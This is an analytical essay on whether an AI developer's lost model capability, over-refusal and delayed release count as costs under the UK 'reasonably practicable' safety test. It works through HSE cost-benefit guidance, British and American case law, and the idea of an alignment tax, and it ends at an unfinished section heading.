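# Lost capability and delayed release as costs in "reasonably practicable" tests for AI risk

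## What the reasonably practicable test asks, and what lost capability means

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 imposes general duties to protect people from the risks of work "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety, enforces the Act together with local authorities. The duty-holder, which HSE defines as the person or organisation that creates the risk, must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Australian rail safety law uses the same phrase. According to the rail regulator's guideline, ONRSR's *Meaning of Duty to Ensure Safety SFAIRP* (2021), duty-holders must eliminate risks so far as is reasonably practicable and minimise those they cannot reasonably eliminate.

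Engineers and risk specialists usually say ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), while statutes use SFAIRP ("so far as is reasonably practicable"). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's new staff, treats the two terms as interchangeable except in formal legal drafting.

In most workplaces, the cost of a safety measure is the price of a guard rail or ventilation system, or the hours a supervisor spends checking that people wear ear defenders. A developer of advanced AI has such expenses too, but its main loss is often that the model does less, serves fewer people or comes out later. It is an open question whether these losses count as costs in the test and, if so, how large they are. HSE has not settled it, and describes its approach to AI at work as still in development.

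### The order of the steps

A duty-holder first identifies which accidents could happen and what safeguards already exist. It then lists the measures that could prevent those accidents or limit the damage, and picks out the ones that count as good practice. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as the standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law when a duty-holder applies them properly to a relevant case. Approved codes of practice and official guidance qualify, and so may the standards of bodies such as ISO, or a well-defined but unwritten industry custom. The duty-holder adopts whatever good practice applies, then considers what else would reduce the risk. It must adopt every further measure that is reasonably practicable.

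In most cases, HSE judges what is reasonably practicable by reference to good practice. It assumes that whoever established the practice weighed cost against risk at the time, so a duty-holder cannot use its own cost calculation to justify departing from it. The duty-holder may do something different only if the alternative controls the risk at least as well. HSE also tells its staff not to enforce a stricter practice merely because some employers have chosen it.

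The last step matters more where there is little established good practice, and HSE gives new technology as an example. In such cases its inspectors return to "first principles" and compare the risk directly with the sacrifice, which is the courts' word for everything on the cost side. A developer working with a new technology has few recognised codes to follow, so the rules for counting costs determine more of what it must do than they would for a boiler owner.

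### The formula, and why it leans towards safety

Inspectors can often make the comparison by common sense. HSE offers two extreme cases: spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees is plainly disproportionate, and spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not. For the harder cases in between, analysts convert both sides into money. The duty-holder must then take the measure unless

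C > DF × B

Here C is the cost of the measure, net of any savings it brings. B is the money value of the harm the measure should prevent. To calculate it, the analyst multiplies the chance of each harm by the number of people it would affect and by an official value for that kind of harm. DF is the disproportion factor, by which the analyst multiplies B before comparing it with C.

The official value of preventing a fatality is about £1 million in 2001 prices. This figure reflects an average person's willingness to pay about £10 to cut their own risk of death by one in 100,000, and HSE stresses that it is not the price of a life.

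The formula is a slight rearrangement of one in UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views that circulated among British pipeline operators. In slides for its members, UKOPA (2006), the operators' association, expressed it in the courts' terms, as sacrifice divided by "quantum of risk". The method is still in use, and the association published a second edition of its own guide, *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), in January of that year.

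The 2004 draft gives the example of a chemical plant with 25 years left to run and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. At the draft's values (£1.25 million for a death, £140,000 for a serious injury, £11,000 for a slight one), removing that risk entirely is worth £6,250 + £1,400 + £550, or £8,200 over the life of the plant. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £82,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a measure that costs £50,000, about six times what it saves, but the reasonably practicable test requires the company to pay for it.

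The tilt has a legal origin. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal put the burden of showing gross disproportion on the defendant, so the duty-holder must take a measure unless it can show that disproportion. There are also practical reasons for the tilt. The duty-holder usually does the calculation, and has to pay for the measure if the calculation favours it. The estimates are also poor. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a since-withdrawn note for inspectors of hazardous installations, HSE accepted that an estimate of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If cost and risk were weighed evenly, an error of that size could excuse a company from a measure that people needed.

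It is less clear how far costs must exceed benefits to be grossly disproportionate. In its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE writes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on this and that it has no algorithm of its own. It accepts only that the required ratio of costs to benefits should rise with the risk, and its rules of thumb go up to about 10. It also does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument in a decision.

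Some lawyers think the test should not be weighted towards safety at all. In *Baker v Quantum* (2011), a judge in the UK's highest court called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) reports that the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce took up the point in November 2025 and proposed a test of what is simply proportionate. (Nail's law firm had proposed essentially the same test to the Taskforce.) In March 2026 ministers accepted the principle of all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations, according to *Building our nuclear nation* (Minhinick, 2026). They told the UK Parliament that they would clarify how proportionality applies in the nuclear sector without reducing protection for workers or the public. According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*,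 the government would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. HSE is also reviewing its guidelines for inspectors, and HSE (2025) refers readers to the National Archives for the 2001 versions. If the disproportion factor fell towards 1, any value a developer could claim for lost capability would be a much stronger defence for omitting a safety measure.

### The tolerability limit

Some risks are too high to be justified by this kind of calculation. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the regulator HSE divides risks into three regions. The lowest region contains "broadly acceptable" risks, which people treat as trivial in daily life. HSE would not usually press for more action there, although the legal duty continues. The middle region contains "tolerable" risks, which people put up with for some benefit, provided the duty-holder keeps them as low as reasonably practicable.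 The highest region contains "unacceptable" risks. HSE would rule out an activity there whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are "exceptional reasons" for keeping the activity.

The tolerability limit is the lower boundary of the top region. For the risk of death, HSE places it at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". For a single accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 people or more, it proposes a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year. Above the limit the formula does not apply, even if C is a thousand times B, so an operator that cannot afford to get below the limit has to stop.

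HSE does not treat these figures as rigid, and says they "rarely bite", because most industries stay well below them and public concern often decides the matter first. The figures also cover only deaths. HSE has published no such figure for, for example, the chance that an AI model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, so anyone applying the framework to AI would have to argue for a limit before relying on one. HSE writes that the framework's principles have not changed since it first published them in 1988.

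The usefulness of an AI system can therefore matter in two ways. It is a reason for society to tolerate the system's risks at all, as people tolerate the risks of gas and electricity. And if a safeguard removes some of that usefulness, the loss may be a cost of the safeguard. A developer who weighs the whole value of a model against one safety measure confuses the two, because the cost of that measure can include only the usefulness it removes.

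### The alignment tax

AI researchers have their own term for the cost of safety, the alignment tax. Aligning an AI system means, roughly, making it behave as people intend, and the tax is the extra cost of a safe system over a less safe one. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano popularised the term. In an early division of the subject, *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) asked separately whether a safe system could compete on performance, cost and date. Jan Leike (2022), who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, split the tax into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, and his division is the one needed here.

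A *performance tax* is a loss of ability. If the unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the aligned one scores less, the model pays a performance tax on that capability. Leike also suggests measuring the loss by the extra computing that would make up for it. If the aligned model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match the old score, it needs twice the computing, a tax of 100%. (Leike puts the tax for best-of-four on a tenth of all tasks at 40%, but counting only the extra answers it comes to 30%.)

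A *development tax* is the effort and money that go into alignment, including researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. Leike roughly guessed that this tax for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on.

A *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time it takes to align a trained model well enough to release. For GPT-3, OpenAI needed about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, the company could reuse enough data and code to finish in three months, though he expected this saving to end once models became too capable for people to judge their work unaided.

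The tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to an untuned model of similar size, because it was hard to get useful work out of the untuned one. *The case for a negative alignment tax* has since taken up the idea. In the legal test, such an improvement would reduce C, because HSE subtracts productivity gains from the cost of a measure if the duty-holder can realise them. If those gains cover the full cost, the developer has no net cost to cite against the measure.

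Leike considered whether companies would adopt alignment methods, and he thought even a 10% performance tax might be too much in a competitive market. The legal question, by contrast, is whether a company has an excuse for leaving a measure out. HSE disregards whether a duty-holder can afford a measure, so that all firms face the same standard. A small developer could not avoid a safeguard by showing that only its larger rivals can afford it.

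### Four costs and three questions

Leike's performance tax is too broad for the reasonably practicable test because it covers losses that a court or regulator might treat quite differently. It helps to separate four kinds of loss that a safety measure can cause an AI developer.

One kind of lost capability is *permanently lower ability*. If a developer leaves dangerous material out of a model's training data and the model ends up worse at chemistry in general, no customer can get the missing skill out of that model.

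*Refusal or restriction of some uses* withholds an ability the system still has. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with safeguards that, according to Leike, made some legitimate uses harder. This category also includes over-refusal, where a system turns down a harmless request because of its safety measures. A developer can reverse this kind of loss by loosening a filter, or reduce it by giving vetted users wider access.

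With *later release*, the same model reaches the same people, after a delay.

*Extra computing* is an ordinary money cost. If a second model checks every answer, the developer pays for more processor time, and that expense counts toward C, like the electricity for a ventilation fan. Most of Leike's development tax counts toward C in the same way.

A developer can sometimes make up for lower ability with extra computing. If spending 20% more on each answer restores the old performance, the developer has lost only money. HSE allows only costs that are necessary and sufficient for the safety measure, and on that principle the developer should claim either the computing bill or the lost performance, whichever is smaller. The forgone capability in dispute is the ability that no reasonable spending would restore, together with the refusals and the delays. The dispute is over three questions.

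Lost capability may count as a cost under the test. The courts speak of sacrifice in "money, time or trouble", which includes lost revenue, and HSE lets duty-holders count productivity losses that result directly from a measure. Treating a company that sells a less capable product the same way as a factory that makes fewer goods is a further step.

In the 2004 draft, the benefits of a measure include those to everyone it protects, but the costs include only what the duty-holder pays or loses. When an AI company's model refuses to help a researcher, the company may lose a small subscription fee and the researcher a month's work. If only the fee counts, the cost C may be a small fraction of the total loss.

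A delay can defer output without losing any of it. In the draft's example, an oil platform shuts down for safety work. The oil is still in the field afterwards, so the operator may not claim it as lost production, and can count little more than the interest on the late income and some extra running costs. If a developer holds back a model for three months, it might likewise earn the same money three months later. But a rival might release something better in the meantime, and some of those sales would then be lost.

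## Court decisions on stopping, slowing or limiting an activity

The phrase "money, time or trouble" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a judgment about a rock fall in a coal mine. Joseph Edwards, a timberman, was walking along an underground roadway at Marine Colliery when a large amount of material fell from the side wall and killed him. The wall was very hard fireclay, with no timber or lining to hold it up. The fall began at a "glassy slant", a slippery surface that does not bind to the rock beside it, in this case a fossilised tree. Nothing on the outside of the wall had shown it was there.

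Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, a mine owner had to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure unless it could prove that this was not reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the Board argued that if it had to support the roadway in question, it would have to support every other roadway in every mine, which would cost too much. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because only some roadways needed support, so the cost of propping all of them was the wrong figure to weigh. The Board had not worked out the right figure. According to a summary of the case by CASCAIDr, a British advice body on social care law, more than half of the existing roads already had artificial support, and the Board's officials had never considered whether this one should.

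In the passage of *Edwards v National Coal Board* that later judges quote, Lord Justice Asquith calls weighing risk against sacrifice a "computation". The owner must do this before an accident, so it cannot construct a justification afterwards. Asquith did not say whose money or time counted as sacrifice. The Board objected to the cost of props, so the court did not need to decide whether lost coal or late delivery would also count.

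An AI developer could easily repeat the Board's mistake. Suppose tests show that a model gives dangerous help in one branch of virology. The cost of a safeguard is what users lose in that branch and in any neighbouring subjects the safeguard affects. The developer cannot add the cost of restricting the model on every subject, or of delaying every later model, unless the same reasoning would require those steps too.

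Sometimes a precaution has to cover everything because nobody can tell where the danger is. In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), a roof fall killed a worker in a mine where the duty was to make the roof secure so far as reasonably practicable. The cause was "slickenside", an unusual geological condition that nobody knew how to detect before a fall. The mine had a system of tapping the roof but did no propping, according to ICLR's report of the case, *Marshall Appellant; and Gotham Co. Ld. Respondents* (1954). The claimant argued that the company could have propped all its roofs. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that it did not have to.

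The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited and others* (2011) sets out Lord Reid's reasons in *Marshall*. The danger was very rare. Props would have involved considerable, though not prohibitive, trouble and expense. They would not have come close to giving complete protection, and they would have given the miners a false sense of security.

Of Lord Reid's reasons, only the expense and trouble of the props are costs in the ordinary sense. The others concern how much risk there was and how much of it the props would have removed. A developer could similarly argue that a filter removes only part of the risk if it stops careless users but determined ones can get past it in an afternoon. It would have more difficulty arguing that the harm is rare, because miners had long experience of how rarely slickenside brought a roof down, and nobody has comparable experience of a new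 kind of model. *Marshall* does help a developer that cannot separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. If the safeguard must therefore apply to everyone, the loss to everyone is the right loss to weigh, provided that the developer has first looked for a narrower safeguard.

### Closing a factory for the night

*Latimer v AEC* (1953), unlike the two mining cases, was about stopping work. AEC employed about 4,000 people at a 15-acre factory in Southall, west of London. On 31 August 1950 an exceptionally heavy rainstorm flooded the factory, and the water mixed with an oily cooling liquid that ran in channels under the floor. The water left a slippery film when it drained away. The company assigned 40 men to clean up, kept 24 volunteers on between shifts, and spread all the sawdust it had, about three tons, but this didn't cover the whole floor. That evening Latimer, a machine operator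 on the night shift, slipped while loading a heavy barrel onto a trolley, and the barrel crushed his ankle.

The trial judge found that the company could have done nothing more to make the floor less slippery, but held that a reasonable employer would have closed the works, or at least the dangerous part. The House of Lords disagreed. Lord Porter said that a court should consider the seriousness of shutting the works and sending the night shift home, and "the importance of carrying on ...". Of the British cases here, this one comes closest to counting lost output as a reason against a safety measure. But Lord Porter did not say whether he meant importance to AEC or to the public, and he had too little information to give the point particular weight.

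He also noted that nobody had given evidence on whether the company could have closed only part of the factory, or how far the whole operation would have slowed if Latimer alone had stopped. Lord Tucker accepted that even a complete closure "may be required" if the danger to employees is grave enough. He did not think this danger was grave enough, noting that nobody else had slipped and no worker had complained.

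Latimer had also sued under the Factories Act 1937, but the judges held that the Act's duty to maintain floors did not cover a temporary film of oil. His remaining claim was in negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care, and the injured person has to prove that failure. Latimer's lawyers had never argued that the factory should have closed, and no witness had discussed it. The trial judge raised the idea himself during a closing speech. Lord Asquith (the judge from *Edwards*, by then promoted) said that evidence of how burdensome a stoppage would have been was "non-existent". Because Latimer had to prove his case, the lack of evidence counted against him.

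The reasonably practicable test puts the burden of proof on the employer, so the same gap in the evidence would count against the company. The House of Lords confirmed that burden in *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan* (1968). Elliott and Appleby, a barrister and a solicitor who write on safety law, explain that it also applies in a prosecution under the 1974 Act, once the prosecution has established that there was a risk. Lord Dyson remarked in *Baker* that the burden of proof decides few cases of this kind, but *Latimer* might have been one of them, because there was no evidence of cost to weigh.

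So a developer who relies on *Latimer* to argue that a delay was too much to ask would need evidence, which AEC never supplied, of what would be lost through the delay and why a smaller step, such as releasing to vetted users or leaving out one feature, would not have been enough. AEC also had only a few hours to respond to a storm it could not have foreseen, and the risk was that someone would slip. A model release is planned over months, and some of the harms that developers test for are much worse than a crushed ankle. Lord Tucker's remark about grave danger could then matter more than the result of the case. Lord Oaksey agreed to that result "not without doubt", and he said that if a jury had found for Latimer on these facts, the appeal judges could not properly have overturned the verdict.

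### How long a duty-holder may take

*Baker* concerns a different kind of delay, the time an employer takes to introduce a precaution. Mrs Baker suffered slight hearing loss after 18 years of exposure to noise of about 85 decibels in a knitting factory. A 1972 official code set 90 decibels as the maximum for an eight-hour day, though it warned that some susceptible people might be harmed below that level. The Factories Act 1961 required employers to make the workplace safe so far as reasonably practicable. The UK Supreme Court held by three to two that an average employer did not breach that duty before 1990 by failing to offer ear protectors to workers exposed to less than 90 decibels.

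The employers won because the majority judged safety by the knowledge and standards of the period, when the official code treated the remaining risk as acceptable. The expense of protection was not the reason. The trial judge had found that a reasonable employer could not have used cost or difficulty as an excuse at any time, and nobody challenged that finding. The case involved no loss of output, since workers in ear muffs can still run a knitting machine.

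Everyone accepted that an employer needs time to act after it should have recognised a problem, but the courts disagreed about how much. The trial judge allowed two years. The Court of Appeal cut this to between six and nine months, reasoning that by then employers must already have known which workshops were too noisy. The Supreme Court restored the two years. Lord Mance cited an earlier judge's list of the steps an employer has to take, including finding a solution, weighing its advantages and disadvantages, buying the equipment, persuading the workforce and trying it out. Two years also fitted the periods legislators commonly allow for new safety rules. Lord Dyson added that the trial judge could reasonably decline to require average employers to provide protection before the new noise regulations came into force.

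This allowance could help a developer that discovers a new risk in a model already in public use and needs time to build a safeguard. It helps much less with an unreleased model. The knitting machines kept running during those two years, and the workers went on losing their hearing. A developer that has not released its model can finish the safeguard first, though it loses time on the market. If it releases the model before adding the safeguard, it has to justify the risk in between. Lord Mance included the "imminence" of a risk among the things to weigh. Hearing loss builds up over decades, but a model could make an attack possible in its first week, so imminence would weigh more heavily against the developer. Lord Mance also thought that nine months might have been enough for Courtaulds, a large textile group, because it had already carried out its noise surveys. Similarly, a developer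 that has already tested a safeguard should need less time than one starting from scratch.

Courtaulds and another large employer, Pretty Polly, were in breach from 1985, five years before the others, because they had understood the risk by the beginning of 1983. The evidence against Courtaulds included its lobbying against a European proposal for an 85-decibel limit. It had objected on grounds of cost and competition without claiming that such noise was harmless, and the trial judge concluded that it must have known of the danger. AI companies have safety researchers, internal test results and public positions on proposed laws, and a court could use any of these to fix the date by which a company should have acted.

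The majority's reliance on the 1972 code may also protect AI developers less than it protected the knitting companies. Lord Dyson said that following an official code will often be a defence to a negligence claim, but not, for example, where heavy lobbying has lowered the code's standards or the code has fallen behind the technology. Either exception might apply to standards that AI companies help to write for a field that changes every few months. A developer that wants to be no more cautious than its rivals can cite an older remark, quoted by Lord Mance, that courts should be slow to blame an employer for not "ploughing a lone furrow". But the judge who made that remark also said that industry practice does not decide the matter, and that an employer is not excused just because others are equally negligent.

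### How far the balance tips

The status of gross disproportion is less settled than HSE's guidance might suggest. Elliott and Appleby point out that Lord Justice Asquith said there was too little evidence in *Edwards* about either the risk or the sacrifice. On their reading, the court stated the test without applying it. They add that in *Marshall*, five years later, none of the judges used the words "gross disproportion", although two referred to Asquith's judgment.

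In *Baker*, the Court of Appeal had said that there must be "at least a substantial disproportion" before an employer could leave out a precaution. Lord Mance called this an "unjustified gloss" on the statute, which he thought simply required the employer to show that it did all that was reasonably practicable. His criticism would apply even more strongly to "gross disproportion", but it was not necessary to the decision, because the majority had already held that the workplace was safe by the standards of the time. Lord Dyson adopted the two paragraphs of Lord Mance's judgment before the remark but did not mention the remark itself, and Lord Saville said briefly that he agreed with Lord Mance and Lord Dyson. Lord Kerr, dissenting, held that the employer must establish gross disproportion, and Lord Clarke, also dissenting, relied on his reasoning. A company that relied on Lord Mance's remark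 to leave out a safeguard would be taking a considerable legal risk.

Elliott and Appleby would go further than Lord Mance. They argue that a crime should require a worse lapse than a civil claim. They suggest that an employer should have to pay compensation if it refuses a measure costing less than about £1.5 million for each death it would prevent, but should be guilty of a crime only if the measure would have cost less than about £0.5 million per death. In the previous section's formula, that is a disproportion factor of one in civil cases and one third in criminal ones. Their argument assumes that the prosecution must prove the whole breach beyond reasonable doubt, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the employer has to prove reasonable practicability.

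The tilt towards safety also appears in ordinary negligence cases, not only under the statutes. Gilles (2002) observes in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law* that English judges who weigh costs against benefits often say a defendant should take a precaution unless it costs disproportionately more than it is worth.

The courts have given no authoritative list of the factors to be weighed, and how they will weigh them is equally uncertain. In *Marshall*, Lord Keith thought there was "no general rule or test" that a court could safely rely on, and he doubted whether it was enough to compare the risk with the sacrifice in money, time or trouble. In *Tangerine Confectionery* and *Veolia*, two criminal appeals heard together in 2011, the Court of Appeal said that the answer depends on all the circumstances, principally the foreseeable risk, the gravity of the injury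 and "the implications of suggested methods of avoiding it". A less capable product is plainly an implication of some safeguards, so a developer could raise that loss, but the wording does not specify how much weight a court should give it.

### The value of an activity to other people

In negligence law, judges have more openly counted benefits to people other than the defendant. Asquith did so in *Daborn v Bath Tramways* (1946), three years before *Edwards*. The driver of a left-hand-drive wartime ambulance had difficulty signalling a right turn and collided with a bus. Asquith held that she was not negligent because the country needed ambulances and had to use the ones available. He observed that limiting every train to five miles an hour would prevent accidents but slow national life intolerably.

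Some economists, including the American judge Richard Posner, have claimed that English law ignores this kind of social benefit. Stevens (2005), in *UK Compensation Bill Published*, a message to a discussion list for lawyers, called that "just wrong" and noted that the defendant in *Daborn* was a private company. This is of limited help to a commercial AI developer, though, because the activity whose value counted was the ambulance service, and the private company ran the bus.

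The Court of Appeal considered the distinction between profit and rescue in *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954). A fire crew was called to help a woman trapped under a heavy vehicle a few hundred yards from the station. The lorry fitted to carry the station's heavy jack was out on another job, so the crew loaded the jack onto an ordinary lorry. When the driver braked, the jack slid and injured a fireman. The court held that the fire service had not been negligent. Lord Justice Denning said that a court must balance the risk against the end to be achieved as well as against the precautions. He added that the fireman would have won if the same accident had happened in a commercial business with no emergency.

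Developers often say that their models will speed up medical research, and *Watt* gives some support for counting that benefit. But the fire crew in *Watt* knew who was in danger, and she could have died while they waited for the right lorry. A developer would need similar evidence that delay would cause harm, for example that a hospital was ready to use the model and had no adequate substitute. A general claim that a better model will eventually save lives is much weaker. The release may also be mostly commercial. A court following Denning would probably give weight to the hospital's use and little to the sale of the same model for writing advertisements, which is a reason to consider giving the hospital access before everyone else.

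*Tomlinson v Congleton Borough Council* (2003) is closer to the problem of over-refusal. An 18-year-old dived into shallow water at a lake in a country park, struck his head on the bottom and was paralysed. The council had put up signs forbidding swimming and planned to cover the beaches with soil and plants to keep people away from the water. Tomlinson argued that it should have done this sooner. The House of Lords rejected his claim. Lord Hoffmann said that reasonable care depends on the likelihood and seriousness of injury, the social value of the activity and the cost of precautions. The beaches gave harmless pleasure to many families, and he thought it unjust to take that away to protect people from an obvious danger.

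The families' loss was not a loss to the council, because nobody paid it to use the beach. If the reasonably practicable test worked in the same way, a developer could count its users' losses from over-refusal as well as its own. But Tomlinson was an adult who chose to dive, so his case fits an AI system whose users knowingly risk their own safety. It is a poor guide where someone uses a model to attack a third party, who has no say and does not benefit from the model.

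Section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006 puts part of this reasoning into statute. A court deciding whether a defendant should have taken a precaution may consider whether requiring it might prevent a "desirable activity" from taking place "at all, to a particular extent or in a particular way", or discourage people from carrying out functions connected with such an activity. The wording fits an AI service that a company withholds, limits to certain users or offers with some functions removed. It fits a delayed release less well, because an activity that starts three months late still takes place. The Act does not define "desirable", and a court may give these effects no weight.

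Section 1 also covers only civil claims, for negligence or breach of statutory duty. The general duties in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 are criminal law, and that Act bars people from suing for a breach of them. To use social value as a defence there, a developer would have to argue by analogy. The analogy has some support, since Lord Mance wrote in *Baker* that the criteria for reasonable practicability must "very largely reflect" those for the common law duty of care, and Lord Dyson adopted that paragraph. However, Lord Mance went on to list the risk, its consequences and the steps that might address it, and did not mention the activity's value to the public.

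### Usefulness in American product law

American courts deal with lost usefulness more directly, because many of the claims they hear are about the design of a product. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of product liability law (1998), which many states follow in some form, a product has a defective design if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. The injured person normally has to show that such a design was available. The court then compares the two designs overall, including their price, how well they work and the range of choice they leave to consumers. If the safer design works less well, that counts against requiring it.

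In *Dreisonstok v Volkswagenwerk* (1974), a passenger in a Volkswagen van was injured when it ran into a pole. She argued that the van should have had more crumple space in front of the seats, as ordinary cars did. The federal appeals court ruled for Volkswagen. The seats were at the very front to leave as much room as possible for passengers and cargo, and the court thought the van should not be judged against a car built for another purpose.

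*Linegar v Armour of America* (1990) concerned a bulletproof vest with separate front and back panels. A Missouri state trooper died when a bullet passed through the gap at the side. A jury found for his family, but the appeals court reversed the verdict because the open sides were obvious and a vest that covered more of the body would have been hotter and harder to move in. A developer could make a similar argument about a model that refuses more often, which would be safer but less useful. The comparison is weaker if the buyer cannot see the gap in protection. The trooper's employer could look at the vest and decide how much protection to give up, but few customers can tell from using a chatbot what it would help a stranger to do.

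In *Barker v Lull Engineering* (1978), the Supreme Court of California held that once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer can be required to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury may consider what a safer design would cost and how it would harm the product and its users. As in the British test, the company has to produce the evidence, but there is no disproportion factor, and any usefulness that customers would lose with a safer design counts in the company's favour.

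Courts have begun to hear product liability claims about chatbots. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbots at length. A federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to continue where they concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of an age check, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The judge was deciding only whether the complaint described a valid claim, and so did not weigh what other users would have lost with a safer design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. If a similar case went to trial under the restatement's rule, the family would probably have to propose a safer chatbot, and the company could respond with evidence of what adult users would lose. Under the rule in *Barker*, the company would have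 to show that the benefit to those users was worth the risk.

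## Regulators' rules on lost and delayed output

The courts have not settled which business losses count as sacrifice, but HSE gives its inspectors detailed rules in a checklist for judging a company's cost-benefit analysis. An HSE official circulated a draft, dated July 2004, to a meeting of UKOPA, the pipeline operators' association, that September. The oil platform and chemical plant examples in the first section come from that draft, in which HSE marked the money values as provisional. HSE had put the checklist on its website by May 2006, when slides for a UKOPA meeting repeated the main rules on costs. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* still lists the checklist among its guidance to staff, for unusual work and for sites where a disaster is possible.

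Newer documents agree with the draft where they overlap. HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis, updated in April 2023, contain the same discount rates and treatment of savings, but no rule on deferred output. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), restates several of the rules in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (October 2025). Both regulators had factories, oil platforms and power stations in mind, so an AI developer would have to argue by analogy.

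### Losses a company may count

Some safety measures reduce output for as long as they are in place. Under the 2004 draft, a company may count these continuing losses as costs, for instance if a measure slows a process or new equipment needs more maintenance. A close equivalent in AI is a second model that checks every answer. If the checks slow the service and the developer has to turn customers away because it has no spare processors, it may count the lost sales as a cost of the measure.

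A less capable model is a harder case because HSE's examples are about the quantity of output, and the model answers as many questions as before, but less well. But a factory that switched to a safer, weaker glue and had to sell its furniture for less could probably count the lower price as a cost, since the loss follows directly from the safety measure. I see no obvious reason to treat a model differently.

 

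Lost capability is hard to prove as a cost because HSE wants a company to justify every conversion into money, and a three-point fall on a mathematics test has no price. The developer would need evidence that customers paid less or left, perhaps from offering both versions of the model to similar groups of customers.

The loss is also measured as profit, not sales. ONR's example is the profit a power station forgoes while it is shut. If a model brings in £10 million a month and costs £7 million a month to run, a month without it costs the developer £3 million. A service that loses money on every answer has no current profit to forgo, however many people use it.

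A company may count the business it loses during a shutdown as a cost, but only if it shuts down solely to install the safety measure. If a power station operator extends a planned outage to install the measure, ONR counts only the extension. Similarly, if a developer holds a model back for three months of safety testing, but its billing system would not have been ready for the first two, the testing has delayed the release by one month.

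Under the 2004 draft, a company that relies heavily on lost production must also show that better timing would not change the result. It must consider doing the work in phases or during planned maintenance. An AI developer would have to explain why it could not test for dangerous abilities while its engineers are still working on speed and price, or why it could not release low-risk features first. It might reply that tests on an unfinished model can miss abilities that the final model has. That is a fair reason to delay the last round of tests, but a weak reason to delay building the test equipment or hiring testers.

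HSE subtracts savings from the cost of a measure rather than adding them to the benefits. This can change the result, because the disproportion factor multiplies only the benefits. In the chemical plant example, preventing all harm to people is worth £8,200, which a factor of ten raises to £82,000. Suppose a measure costs £120,000 and should save the company £30,000 in damage to its own plant. The net cost is £90,000, which is more than £82,000, so the company may leave the measure out. If the company added the £30,000 to the benefits, it would compare £120,000 with ten times £38,200, or £382,000, and would have to go ahead. HSE notes in the draft that some companies do this, and that it can bias the result towards safety.

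A developer's savings might include refunds it no longer pays or computing it no longer spends on abusive requests. HSE does not require a company to consider the customers, market share and reputation it would lose after an accident. In UKOPA's *Comments of HSE Papers on CBA in support of ALARP Decisions* (2004), a response to the draft, pipeline operators pointed out that these losses can dominate an analysis. Leaving them out is lopsided, since a developer could count the customers who leave because a safeguard annoys them but ignore those it would keep by avoiding a scandal.

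### Output that comes late

HSE allows much less for output that a company only postpones, like the oil that stays in the ground while a platform is shut. The 2004 draft distinguishes plants that must close on a fixed date, which lose the output permanently, from those whose life depends on operating time, such as oilfields. An oilfield's owner can count interest, the running costs of the idle period, and any increase in running costs at the end of the field's life.

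Interest on delayed profit can be a large sum when the delay is long. If the owner recovers £1 million of profit only when the field closes in 25 years, that profit is worth about £423,000 today at 3.5% a year, the lowest rate HSE accepts for future costs. Interest matters far less over a delay of a few months.

Suppose a developer expects £100 million in profit from one year of sales of a model, and a safety measure delays the launch by three months. If the whole year of sales moves back by three months, the developer loses about £0.9 million at a discount rate of 3.5%, or £2.4 million at 10%, which may be closer to the return its investors expect. But if a rival's better model will end those sales on a fixed date, the developer has nine months to sell instead of twelve and loses about £25 million, between ten and thirty times as much.

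On this reasoning, a model's life looks closer to the kind set by calendar time, because customers switch when a better model appears, whoever makes it. But if the developer's own next model will replace it, and the delay pushes that next model back too, most of the income comes later rather than being lost.

HSE's allowance for running costs could cover engineers' salaries and the rent on idle processors during the delay, but it would not cover processors that the developer uses in the meantime to train something else.

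A developer might also argue that it would lose customers for years if it launched late, because people who choose a rival's model seldom switch back. The draft is unclear on whether such losses count. HSE limits lost production to what the company loses "during the delay", but elsewhere lets the company count continuing losses that result from the measure. The first rule suits a plant whose customers return when it reopens. A developer using the second would at least need figures from earlier launches on how many customers went elsewhere and stayed.

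### Whose losses count

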